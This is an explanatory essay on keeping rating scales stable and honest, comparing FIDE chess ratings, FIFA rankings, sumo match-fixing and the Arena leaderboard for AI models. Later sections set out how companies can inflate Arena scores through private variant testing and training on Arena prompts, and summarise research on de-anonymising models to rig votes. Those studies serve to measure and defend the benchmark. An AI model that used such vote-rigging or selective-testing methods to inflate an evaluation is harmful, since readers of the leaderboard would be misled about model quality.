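*FIDE rating changes* (vladchess, 2024), by the chess coach Vlad Ghita, compares newcomers before and after the reform. Players who joined between March and October 2024 averaged 1,571 on the October list. Applying the March formula to the previous year's newcomers would have given an average of 1,599, so the hypothetical draws had not visibly raised the entry level. However, the two groups may have differed in strength. Over the same seven months, the average rating fell by three points among players aged 20 to 38 and by seven among older players.

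In *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025), Ghita found that the average rating of all players fell by about one point a month from March 2024 to June 2025, and that ratings fell at every level he examined, including the top 1%. He calls this deflation, but newcomers may explain much of it. About 3,500 joined each month, in a pool of roughly half a million. If the existing average was 1,700 and the newcomers averaged 1,571, their arrival alone would lower the average by 0.9 points a month.

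Ghita's later analysis, *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, extends to the end of 2025 and also advertises his book on the subject. He finds that players under 18 have gained points more slowly since the reform, which suggests that they now enter the list less underrated. But he concludes that the mechanism "remained intact". A player rated 1,900 who draws with an equally strong junior listed at 1,500 still loses 8.4 points. These results suggest that the reform reduced the deflation without ending it. FIDE could measure what is left by repeating Sonas's comparison of expected and actual scores with games played since March 2024.

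The reform also could not align the ratings of different countries. Milvang noted that the average rating was 1,803 in Germany and 1,298 in India, and that nobody could tell from these figures whether the difference was real. Ghita analysed nearly 200,000 international games from 2025 and estimated that Vietnamese players were underrated by 101 points and Chinese players by 100, while Swiss and Austrian players were overrated by 64. More than 80% of the year's rated games were between players from the same federation, so there were few games that could help align the national scales.

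### A fixed yardstick for old games

A shift in the whole scale is harder to detect, because it does not affect the results of games. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) therefore rated players by their moves rather than their results. A chess engine, a program much stronger than any human, evaluates the available moves in each position. Better players choose the engine's best move more often, and their position worsens less when they choose another. The same engine can evaluate games from 1976 and 2009 by the same standard.

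*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* compares the quality of moves in games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009. It uses games in which both players were within ten points of a round rating such as 2,200 or 2,600. At each rating, the quality of the moves differed little or not at all between the periods. This contradicts the belief, held by many chess players, that ratings had become inflated.

Grading moves with a chess engine measures something slightly different from a rating. Regan explains in *Should these quantities be linear* (2023) that modern players know more about chess than their predecessors and need more computer preparation just to keep their place. If everyone improves equally, their results against one another stay the same while the quality of their moves rises. The engine can measure this shared improvement, but part of it may be memorised preparation. The analyst also has to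 keep the engine and its settings the same, or scores from different periods won't be comparable.

Regan, who had supported Sonas's proposal, later used a chess engine to check the 2024 reform. He argues that if ratings are evenly spaced, a graph of move quality against rating should be a straight line. One such graph for 2010–2019 had a kink near 2,000, which Sonas's formula almost exactly straightened. In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Week 2+*, Regan reports some curvature in the second half of 2024, possibly because FIDE had raised the lowest ratings too far. By the end of January 2025 the lines were straight and he judged the correction "in good order", although he did not think FIDE could keep the 1,400 floor. This is consistent with Ghita's falling averages, since ratings can stay evenly spaced while all of them slowly decline.

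### How tasting panels hold a standard

A trained panel keeps its scale steady with reference samples. For example, sugar solutions of known concentration can mark fixed points on a sweetness scale, and assessors taste them again before they score a product. The panel leader also repeats samples without telling the assessors and retrains anyone whose scores for them have changed. A stored sauce is a less reliable long-term reference than a sugar solution because the sauce changes as it ages, while a laboratory can mix the same solution again in ten years.

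A reference sample also helps separate a change in the product from a change in the judges. Suppose a panel scores the reference at 6.0 and a biscuit at 7.0 in January, then scores them at 5.5 and 6.5 in June. Both scores fell by the same amount, so the change is probably in the judges, not the biscuit.

Retraining would defeat the purpose of a consumer panel, which has to keep its own tastes. It is therefore important to know whether testing changes those tastes. *The Effect of Continued Testing Upon Consumer Evaluation of Beef Loin Steaks* (Rhodes, Jordan and colleagues, 1958) reports a 12-week study of 60 families in Columbia, Missouri. Each week, two adults in each family ate a pair of steaks of different grades, rated both on a nine-point liking scale and named the one they preferred. Each family repeatedly received steaks from the same few carcasses, so changes in the meat could explain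 little of any trend.

The average ratings varied from week to week but showed almost no trend. Preferences for one of the lower grades, Commercial Cow, fell very slightly. Differences between families were much larger. Two or four families ate steaks from each of 60 loins, and their ratings differed significantly for 25 of the loins. Rhodes and colleagues concluded that researchers should collect two or three repeats per family from as many families as possible. The sample was too small to represent even the town's population, but it gives no sign that three months of judging changes people's preferences.

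The steaks in the Missouri study were much the same in week 12 as in week 1, but Arena's voters see new models every month and may learn to notice faults they once missed. The study is therefore better evidence for combining a few months of votes from regular users than for combining votes from 2023 and 2026.

### What changes while a model stays the same

A frozen AI model does not improve the way a junior player does. Arena also fits all its votes together, so a new model does not have to take points from older ones to reach its correct rating. Arena's ratings can still drift, because the hosted version of a model, the prompts, the voters and the competing models can all change.

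If the Bradley-Terry model is right, stronger rivals alone don't distort an AI model's rating, because the method accounts for their strength. Stricter voters need not affect ratings either, because the better answer still wins if users become equally harder to please about both answers. Ratings change only if people start to value different qualities, such as brevity over detail, or ask for different things.

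Arena handles some of these changes by collecting fresh votes. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing before release, and it removes the mark once enough new votes arrive. Arena says the score may shift as prompts and votes change after launch. To get a score at launch under Arena's early-release rules, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

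A model can also perform differently depending on who runs it. In September 2025 Arena listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 that ran on an outside platform separately from the version hosted by its maker, ByteDance. In August 2026 it changed the published scores of two versions of another image model, Cosmos3, to reflect their native service rather than that platform. Readers can use separate listings to see whether the host made a difference, but they should not compare a replaced score with the earlier one.

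On 12 July 2026 Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores for code, vision, documents and search to votes cast from 1 July onwards. The model had joined these leaderboards in mid-June. Arena gave no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting for a change in the model or a problem with the votes. The announcement did not mention the text leaderboard, where Fable 5 had also appeared since June. If the model had changed, its text score would combine votes on two versions.

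Arena also revises its past data. In October 2025, it narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new definition to old data. When it began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it planned to add those from March to May gradually over the following month, so a model's score could change because of votes cast weeks earlier. Anyone comparing the April and June leaderboards should recalculate both from the same kinds of votes.

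Retiring models, which Arena calls deprecation, makes comparisons over time harder. Arena keeps a retired model's old battles but adds no new ones. The model's position relative to a current model then depends on models that were compared with both, and on the assumption that those models performed equally well with the voters and prompts of each period.

### How Arena's choice of scale affects its scores

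Arena does not say in its policy or changelog which point on its scale stays fixed. In 2024 the site's public ranking code fixed one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and placed the others relative to it. Another common method is to fix the average rating.

Fixing one model's score and fixing the average score give different results when a strong model arrives. Suppose three models score 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200, and a new model is 200 points stronger than the best of them. If the weakest model's score is fixed at 1,000, the new model scores 1,400 and the other scores don't change. If the average is fixed at 1,100, the new model scores 1,325 and each older model falls by 75 points. A leaderboard with a fixed average would therefore show old models declining even if they performed as well as before.

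Holding one model's score fixed prevents this shift, but the gaps between scores can still widen. If the leader is 400 points above the fixed model and users begin to ask harder questions that widen every gap by 5%, the leader's score rises by 20 points, although no model has improved. A change of prompts can have a much larger effect, as the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on general and expert prompts showed. The votes from converted chats also come from harder prompts on average, so they could account for part of any rise in the top scores after May 2026.

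### When a higher top score means progress

Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 on general prompts in December 2025, and the leading version of Gemini 4 scored 1,526 on the text leaderboard in November 2026. If these scores were comparable, the 61-point difference would mean Gemini 4 could be expected to win 59% of battles between them. But the scores come from two leaderboards, and Arena changed its data and added a new source of votes between those dates.

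Comparing both models' scores on the same day's leaderboard is safer, because one calculation covers all the votes. Even then, many of the older model's votes may come from earlier users and prompts. Direct battles between the old and new leaders would avoid this problem, because the same people would judge both models on the same requests. If the new leader wins clearly more than half of these battles, it is better at satisfying Arena's current users. If it wins only on current prompts, and not on a sample of older ones, its lead reflects a change in what users want as well as a better model.

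Arena could make such comparisons routine by permanently keeping a few reference models in its battles. These should be open-weight models, because anyone can store the files and run them years later, whereas a company can withdraw or alter a hosted model. Arena would also have to keep their settings fixed, including any standing instructions and the amount of randomness in their answers. Chess has no equivalent, because the players of 1976 can't play today at their old strength.

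One reference model is enough to fix the zero point of the scale, but detecting whether the scale has stretched requires at least two, of different strengths. Suppose the gap between them grows from 200 points to 220 in a year. Neither model has changed, so the prompts or voters must now be separating them more clearly. Suppose last year's leader was 380 points above the weaker reference and this year's is 440 above it. If all gaps have widened by 10%, the new leader's 440 points equal 400 on last year's scale, so it is 20 points, not 60, stronger than the old leader.

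Measuring a change in the gap between two reference models to within ten points would take about 18,500 decisive battles per model each year. That is feasible for a site whose models average about 40,000 battles each. Arena would also need to replace the references as the leaders move further ahead, since battles between mismatched models are less informative. It could introduce each new reference while the old one was still close enough to the leaders, and run both for a year to connect their scales.

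## Preventing entrants from choosing their opponents and results

Rating formulas don't adjust for how results were selected, but entrants often have some control over which results are included. A chess player decides which tournaments to enter, a football association decides which friendly matches to arrange, and an AI company decides how many versions of a model to test and which one to release. This isn't cheating, but the organiser should write the rules so that such choices don't raise a rating by themselves.

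### Chess's 400-point rule

Under FIDE's 400-point rule, a rating gap of more than 400 points counts as exactly 400. At that gap, the favourite's expected score is 92%. A grandmaster with K = 10 who is rated at least 400 points above an opponent therefore gains 0.8 points for a win and loses 4.2 for a draw or 9.2 for a loss. According to *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, by the grandmaster David Smerdon (2023), the cap exists because Elo's formula predicts results less accurately as the gap grows.

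In 2025 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, wanted the place reserved for a high-rated player in the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world chess title. He had to play 40 classical games to qualify, so he entered small events such as the Iowa Open and the Louisiana State Championship. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that he won all 11 games, against opponents rated 2250 at most, and gained nine rating points.

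Nakamura's perfect score in 11 games is weak evidence by itself that the cap favoured him. A player with a true 92% chance of winning each game, and no draws, would win all 11 about 40% of the time. The rating gaps are better evidence. He was rated more than 500 points above every opponent, and without the cap FIDE's table would have given him an expected score of at least 97%.

From 1 October 2025, FIDE removed the 400-point cap for players rated 2650 and above, a group of about 70 grandmasters. They now gain nothing from beating someone rated more than 735 points below them. In an example from ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a player rated 2650 who faces one rated 1900 loses 5 points for a draw and 10 for a defeat. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said that at least five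 other players above 2650 had regularly entered events where they faced a series of very low-rated opponents.

Less than two years earlier, Sonas had found that the cap was almost exactly right. He collected games with a gap of at least 412 points, where the table's expected score rises above 92%, and calculated the favourites' actual scores. The last column of the table shows what the favourites would earn for those scores under the cap.

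| Years | Average score of favourites rated 2400–2799 | Average gain per game, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | over 95% | over 0.3 points |
| 2016–2017 | 94.2% | 0.22 points |
| 2022–2023 | 92.1% | 0.01 points |

Favourites rated below 2400 scored 92% or less in every period. Sonas used these figures to recommend the cap for everyone, and FIDE adopted his recommendation in March 2024.

Sonas's average includes both games like a 2450-rated player against one rated 2030 and games like a 2750-rated player against one rated 1900. The 2450 player may well score less than 92%, and the 2750 player will probably score more. If players took whatever opponents they were given, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out, because 92% is right on average. But a player who can choose opponents will pick the games in which 92% is too low. Someone who really scores 98% in such games gains an average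 of 0.6 rating points from each.

FIDE had tried another remedy in January 2022, when it let each player benefit from the cap only once per tournament. It wanted to stop a few players from using the cap to collect points. Smerdon traces the idea to rumours in 2019 that the Czech grandmaster Igor Rausis had used the cap to climb from about 2500 to almost 2700 in six years. Rausis was actually cheating with a computer. About 24,000 players lost an average of 3.2 points each under the restriction, including thousands who had not been using the cap to collect points. It mainly hurt professionals who depend on open tournaments, where many opponents are far weaker. The Indian grandmaster R. R. Laxman lost 24 points over 53 games.

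The English grandmaster David Howell made a similar criticism of the 2025 change. He called it "short-sighted and flawed", said that this kind of point-gathering had never been a big issue, and objected to the 2650 cut-off as arbitrary. He expected players who earn their living from open tournaments to lose points or stay away. Sutovsky had already addressed part of this, saying that 2650 is roughly the level of the world's top 100, who rarely meet low-rated opponents, while grandmasters between 2500 and 2650 often do and keep the cap. FIDE's announcement gives no scores for players above 2650, so it is hard to tell whether the full table treats them fairly. If they score 96% where the table expects 99%, they will lose 0.3 points a game without playing badly.

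The new wording also makes the rating changes in these games unequal. The weaker player's loss is still capped, so someone with K = 20 who loses to a grandmaster drops 1.6 points, while the grandmaster may gain nothing. Those points leave the rating pool, which adds slightly to the deflation that FIDE was trying to reduce in 2024.

Howell proposed a narrower rule, which would require a minimum average rating for the opponents of anyone trying to qualify for the Candidates by rating. It would have left the rating formula unchanged and restricted access to the Candidates place that gave players a reason to seek weak opponents. FIDE later removed that place, and ChessBase's *Qualification paths for 2028 Candidates* (2026) reports that the 2028 tournament will have none for the highest-rated player.

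Grandmaster Oleksandr Bortnyk accused FIDE of "stealing" points by applying the change retroactively, TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. Players choose events based on the rules in force when they enter, so an organiser who closes a loophole can avoid this complaint by applying the new rule only to events that start after the announcement.

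### Friendlies in the FIFA ranking

Until 2018, a national football team could rise in the world ranking by not playing. FIFA, the sport's governing body, awarded points for each match and averaged them over the year. It calculated the points by multiplying the result (3 for a win, 1 for a draw), the importance of the match (1 for a friendly, 2.5 for a World Cup qualifier, 4 for the World Cup itself) and the opponent's strength. Strength was 200 for the top-ranked team and 200 minus the team's rank for all others. FIFA also made a small adjustment for the continent.

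Suppose a team has averaged 1,000 points over eight matches and then beats the 50th-ranked team in a friendly. The win is worth 3 × 1 × 150 = 450 points, and the team's average falls to 939. Even beating the best team in the world would earn only 600 points and lower the average, so a successful team could protect its ranking only by refusing friendlies.

Poland played only one friendly in the year before the October 2017 ranking, which decided the seeding for the 2018 World Cup. Poland was a top seed and Spain was not. Playing so few friendlies helped Poland, but so did winning its qualifying group.

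In 2018 FIFA replaced the average with a version of the Elo system:

new points = old points + I × (actual result − expected result)

The weight I is 5 or 10 for a friendly and up to 60 for a World Cup match, and the expected result uses a scale of 600 points instead of 400. A team 300 points stronger than its opponent has an expected result of 0.76, so it gains 2.4 points for winning a friendly with a weight of 10. A win can no longer lower a team's total. If the ratings are right, a team ends up with the same total on average whether it plays a match or skips it.

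In any rating system, a correctly rated entrant should gain no rating points, on average, from any contest it could choose to enter or avoid. Nakamura's games failed this test because the cap set his expected score too low. Arena goes further and chooses the opponents itself. But an AI company can still test many models on Arena and release only one. Chess players have no such choice, because FIDE rates every game in a registered event.

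### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how companies used this choice. They combined data from about two million battles with old copies of the leaderboard, covering 243 public models from 42 companies and institutions. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

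Public data left out the private tests, so Singh and colleagues looked for them on the site. From January to March 2025, their script started 5,864 battles, asked both models in each who they were and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the script should not have affected the ranking. On the main leaderboard, the researchers found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the image leaderboard.

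These counts are approximate because models sometimes misstate their maker, and the researchers could not identify who made 14 others. The period also included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4, so a company that launched a model at another time could have run just as many tests without the researchers seeing them. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

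Arena answered that there was no secret policy. It had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the charge that Arena kept Cohere out, but the comparison omits Meta and Google, and some of Cohere's tests were part of the study.

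Arena added that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a company still chooses which score the public sees if it tests dozens of variants and releases the highest scorer.

### Sampling, removals and access to data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, one model from Google and one from OpenAI each took part in 34% of the sampled battles. The highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

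Comparing busiest days exaggerates the difference. The script ran only about 100 to 200 battles a day, so daily figures vary by chance, and a company with many models observed on many days is more likely to have an unusually high one. Singh and colleagues criticise the same selection effect in Arena's scores. But chance can't explain a difference between 34% and 3%, and Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often.

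Most of the disagreement over how much of Arena's data went to open models comes from definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and, separately, 29.7% for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download under a more restrictive licence. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data.

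Removals were also less one-sided than they first appear. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. Arena was retiring most models of every kind, usually without saying so, but proprietary models were nearly twice as likely as the others to remain active.

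Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task to show why removing models might affect the scores. The second kind of task became more common halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the order of all four, because the retired model was never tested on the tasks it was better at. One rival's chance of beating it was 90% on the first kind of task and 20% on the second. Arena's prompts also change, and the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. But few pairs of models would show a reversal as large as the simulated one.

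More battles also give a company more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. An AI judge compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
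|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that results from a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge are no evidence of gains on the live site. That is too strong, since ArenaHard was designed to predict Arena's ranking, and 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. But the size of the gain may be different with human voters. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the model learned only how to do well on Arena, because a multiple-choice test of knowledge would hardly detect better conversation.

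### Two identical submissions

In March 2025 Cohere submitted two identical copies of its model Aya Vision 8B under different codenames, without telling Arena that they were the same. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Cohere also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not differ meaningfully. The 17-point difference between the copies is consistent with chance. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two equal models with errors of that size will differ by 12 points on average.

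This does not answer the criticism from Singh and colleagues, which does not depend on the copies differing in strength. A company that released the higher-scoring copy would have published 1,069 instead of 1,052, and the difference would have come from luck alone. When intervals overlap, choosing the higher score mostly selects for luck.

The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so at least part of it is probably real. The two versions came from the final round of Cohere's own selection, and each had done slightly better than the other on some tests.

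### How far luck raises the best of several scores

Suppose a company tests 10 equally good variants and each gets 1,000 votes, which gives each score a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 10 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will on average be about 17 points too high (1.54 × 11). With 27 variants, the multiplier is 2.0 and the highest score is on average about 22 points too high.

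| Equal variants tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each | Excess with 40,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The first few variants add the most points. Going from one variant to three adds 9 points at 1,000 votes, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 3. An excess of 22 points is large on a leaderboard where 35 points separate first place from fifteenth.

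For equal variants, the two sides in the dispute hardly disagree. Arena simulated 50 tests with 3,000 votes each and found an excess of about 11 points. The appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 for the same case, using a formula that is an upper limit:

excess ≤ standard error × √(2 ln N)

where N is the number of variants. The table's figure of 14 lies between the two.

Fresh votes remove this excess because the luck that helped a variant win its private test does not continue after release. The bias disappears at once if Arena counts only votes cast after release. If Arena also keeps the earlier votes, the bias shrinks in proportion to their share of the total. A model that was 22 points too high after 1,000 votes would be 11 points too high at 2,000 votes, about 7 at 3,000 and half a point at 40,000. The score is therefore most inflated in the first days after a launch, when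 it also gets the most publicity.

### Real differences between variants

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher. A summary box in the paper says about 100 points from only 10 variants, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix. Arena attacked the claim of 100 points or more, and much of the argument was about that larger number.

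*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that Arena published with its reply, identifies the main problem, which is that the simulation adds together chance error in the scores and real differences between the variants. For the best of 20 variants to come out 50 points ahead, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Chance error after 3,000 votes is only about 6 points, so nearly all of the simulated gain must come from differences in quality that the researchers assumed.

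Real variants do differ in strength, as the two versions of Aya Vision 32B suggest. Suppose the true strengths of 10 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes, which gives its score a standard error of about 11 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points, and the best one is on average 35 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points are real, and the other 8 are luck that would disappear, on average, if the variant were scored again on new votes.

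Arena considers the lasting part a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. If the company releases the variant it tested, its customers get a model that Arena's voters prefer. The published score is then correct, and the formula doesn't need to change.

Singh and colleagues object to what the ranking implies about the companies. If a rival's average model is 15 points stronger, but the rival enters only one model, chosen without Arena's help, the company with 10 variants will still typically finish 12 points ahead. Readers would be wrong to take that lead as a sign of better research, though the winning model would still be the one voters prefer. The gain is also specific to Arena's voters and prompts, so a hospital that ran its own tests on the same 10 variants might choose a different one.

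Access to private testing affects the ranking even if every published score is accurate. Arena's reply that all companies may take part answers this problem better than its figures on selection bias do, but permission alone does not make access equal. Each variant costs money to train and run, so a university with one model can't use an offer to test 27.

### What the critics asked for and what Arena changed

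*The Leaderboard Illusion* ends with five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy as it stood in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants, with no retractions | Arena gives the results for unreleased variants only to the company, which may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Companies may test several, with no limit except the site's capacity |
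| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas; Arena may retire a model if a newer one replaces it or cheaper ones are better |
| Show a pair more often when its result is uncertain | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully adopted only the last of these, but it has added rules of its own. In its 2025 reply, it promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. The present rule covers every score based on votes from before release, so it applies even to a company that tested only three variants. But the policy now requires only "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number.

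The released model must match the tested one. This rule prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 launch, when Meta's high-scoring entry turned out to differ from the model it released. A company must also keep its model available for at least 30 days, which gives voters time to correct a lucky early score.

Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can pause it or end it early, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. This prevents a company from stopping the test when its score happens to be high, or from hiding a low one. These rules do not apply to unreleased models, so a company that is unsure about a model has good reason to test it privately first.

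These rules deal well with luck if there are many fresh votes and readers notice the "preliminary" mark, but they do little about unequal numbers of attempts. A limit of three variants would reduce both effects. If each variant received 1,000 votes and all were equally good, the top score would overstate the model's true strength by an expected 9 points, compared with 22 points for 27 variants. The limit would have to cover a whole launch, as Singh and colleagues also suggest, because a company could get round a limit on simultaneous tests by running one batch after another.

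Willison asked for something simpler, a footnote to each leading score giving the number of variants the company had tested and the scores of those it did not release. From the number alone, readers could calculate how much luck could have added to the score. With all the scores, they could also estimate how much of the gain was real. If 10 variants with standard errors of 11 points have scores that vary by about 11 points, luck explains the differences, and the winner's score will probably drop. If the scores vary by 23 points, most of the winner's lead should last. Arena could protect the companies' plans by publishing the number of variants and the spread of their scores without naming any unreleased model.

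## Preventing dishonest votes and fixed results

A company that tests 27 variants of a model still depends on voters' honest preferences, but players and voters can also falsify results. Rating formulas can't detect this, so organisers have to make false results harder to produce or find them afterwards.

### Closed pools

In the 1990s Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence in Virginia, organised rated chess tournaments in his prison. Grinberg reports in *Killer Bloodgood* that Bloodgood played 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments over five years. His rating rose from 1,873 in the late 1970s to 2,712 by the end of 1996, high enough to qualify for the US championship. Outsiders who had played him in the prison thought his real strength was nearer 1,700. The American federation, US Chess, investigated and did not invite him.

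*Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*, a profile on a chess database, reports that he won over 91% of these games and that many people believe he bribed or manipulated his opponents. Bloodgood said he had done nothing wrong and blamed the rating system.

His win rate doesn't show how strong he was. A score of 91% corresponds to a gap of about 400 points, which fits a 2,700 player facing opponents of 2,300 as well as a 1,700 player facing opponents of 1,300. The whole pool was overrated, and Grinberg notes that several other inmates also had master ratings. If overrated newcomers enter a closed pool and then lose, the regulars gain their points, and the regulars' ratings inflate, the reverse of the deflation that FIDE suffered. Deliberate losses would speed this up, but it can happen without them. Even 25 games against well-matched outsiders would have exposed an error of 1,000 points.

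US Chess now restricts two-player matches, the simplest kind of closed pool (Glickman and Doan, 2025, *The US Chess Rating system*). Both players need established ratings no more than 400 points apart. A player's rating can change by at most 50 points in one match, and by at most 100 points in total from matches over 180 days and 200 over three years. The federation's executive director can also set a ceiling on an individual player's rating.

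These limits don't cover small tournaments like Bloodgood's. A post on the federation's forum, *Closed Tournaments and Pre-Tournament Publicity*, suggests reviewing any event with more than two players and more than ten games if one player plays in over 75% of them. In a four-player round robin, each player plays in half the games, so the rule would flag few ordinary events.

### Losing on purpose

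Many American chess tournaments have separate sections, with cash prizes, for players below a certain rating. A stronger player can lose games on purpose to enter a lower section and win its prize, which is called sandbagging. Rating floors limit how far a player's rating can fall. Glickman and Doan's rules set the floor by subtracting 200 points from a player's highest established rating and rounding down to a multiple of 100. Floors range from 1,200 to 2,100. A player whose highest established rating is 1,941 can't fall below 1,700.

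That player could still reach an under-1,800 section after about a dozen deliberate losses, and would score about 75% there against opponents rated 1,750. Because the first rule only limits the advantage from sandbagging, a second rule limits how often a player can profit from it. Anyone who wins $4,000 or more in an under-1,800 section gets a floor of 1,800 and can't enter that section again.

Floors also affect honest players who decline. A player whose strength has fallen to 1,500 but whose floor is 1,700 loses no points for a defeat, while the winner gains as many as for beating a player whose strength is really 1,700. This adds unearned points to the pool. Glickman notes in *Ratings Committee Report* (2026) that ratings still cluster at values that look like floors.

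Arena has no separate prizes for lower-rated models, so a company has little reason to make its model lose. Dishonest voters there are more likely to try to raise a model's rating or lower its rivals' ratings.

### How sumo results revealed match-fixing

Floors don't help when both competitors benefit from a false result. A professional sumo wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. An extra win is usually worth about three places in the official ranking, but the eighth win is worth about 11 because it secures a winning record. A wrestler who starts the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has more to gain than an opponent with eight wins has to lose.

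Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn’t Everything*, looked for signs of match-fixing in more than 32,000 sumo bouts from 1989 to 2000. They found that 12.2% of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight, whereas both figures would be 19.6% if every bout were a coin flip. Wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected on the last day, about 15 points more often the day before, and 11 points more often the day before that.

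Wrestlers might simply try harder when a win matters more, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort would not explain:

- **Repayment.** When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had won the crucial bout won about 8 points less often than usual. By their second meeting, the results had returned to normal. Wrestlers who had lost the crucial bout showed no new drop.
- **The opponent's motives.** The excess disappeared when the opponent was competing for one of the tournament's prizes and so had a reason to win.
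- **Publicity.** It also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of match-fixing.
- **Insiders' accusations.** Two former wrestlers had named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the accused met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than usual. Bouts involving the wrestlers named as honest showed no significant excess.

The repayment pattern is especially hard to explain by effort. The evidence on publicity is weaker because it comes from only three tournaments.

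If fixing caused all the excess wins, half of the crucial last-day bouts were fixed, since an equal mix of certain wins and even contests gives a win rate of 75%. In that case, one in three wins in those bouts was honest. The statistics are strong evidence that match-fixing was common, but they are not enough to convict a wrestler of fixing any one bout.

### Simulated attacks on Arena

In 2025, two research teams showed that attackers could often identify the models on Arena even though the site hides their names. Both teams had warned Arena in 2024, and both simulated their attacks on about 1.7 million past votes instead of manipulating the live ranking.

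*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and four universities, identified most of the models it tested with over 95% accuracy. In its simulations, the attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be present.

| Change in the target's rank | Dishonest votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
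| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results for the top five range from 163 to 3,125 votes. An attacker needs far more conversations than votes because the site chooses the models at random. If all 129 models are equally likely to be chosen, each appears in only about one battle in 65.

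Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who voted dishonestly even in battles without the target model. Chatbot Arena calculates all its ratings together, so a vote between two other models can slightly change the target's position. With 20,000 battles, this attacker raised six target models by about ten places on average, compared with four places for an attacker who voted dishonestly only when the target appeared. The targets started around 92nd place on average, so the result is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could change the leader.

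The number of dishonest votes required depends mainly on how many honest ones the target already has. If a model has n honest battles and an attacker adds v false wins against equally strong opponents, then, for small v,

gain in rating ≈ 347 × v/n

New models are the easiest to manipulate because they have fewer battles. A model with 1,000 battles would need about 15 false wins to gain 5 points, the gap between first and second place on Text Arena in November 2026, while a model with 40,000 battles would need about 580. Sites that show new models more often to collect votes quickly make manipulation even easier.

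### What is known about the live site

In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. It reported no vote fraud in its changelog between late April and late October 2026.

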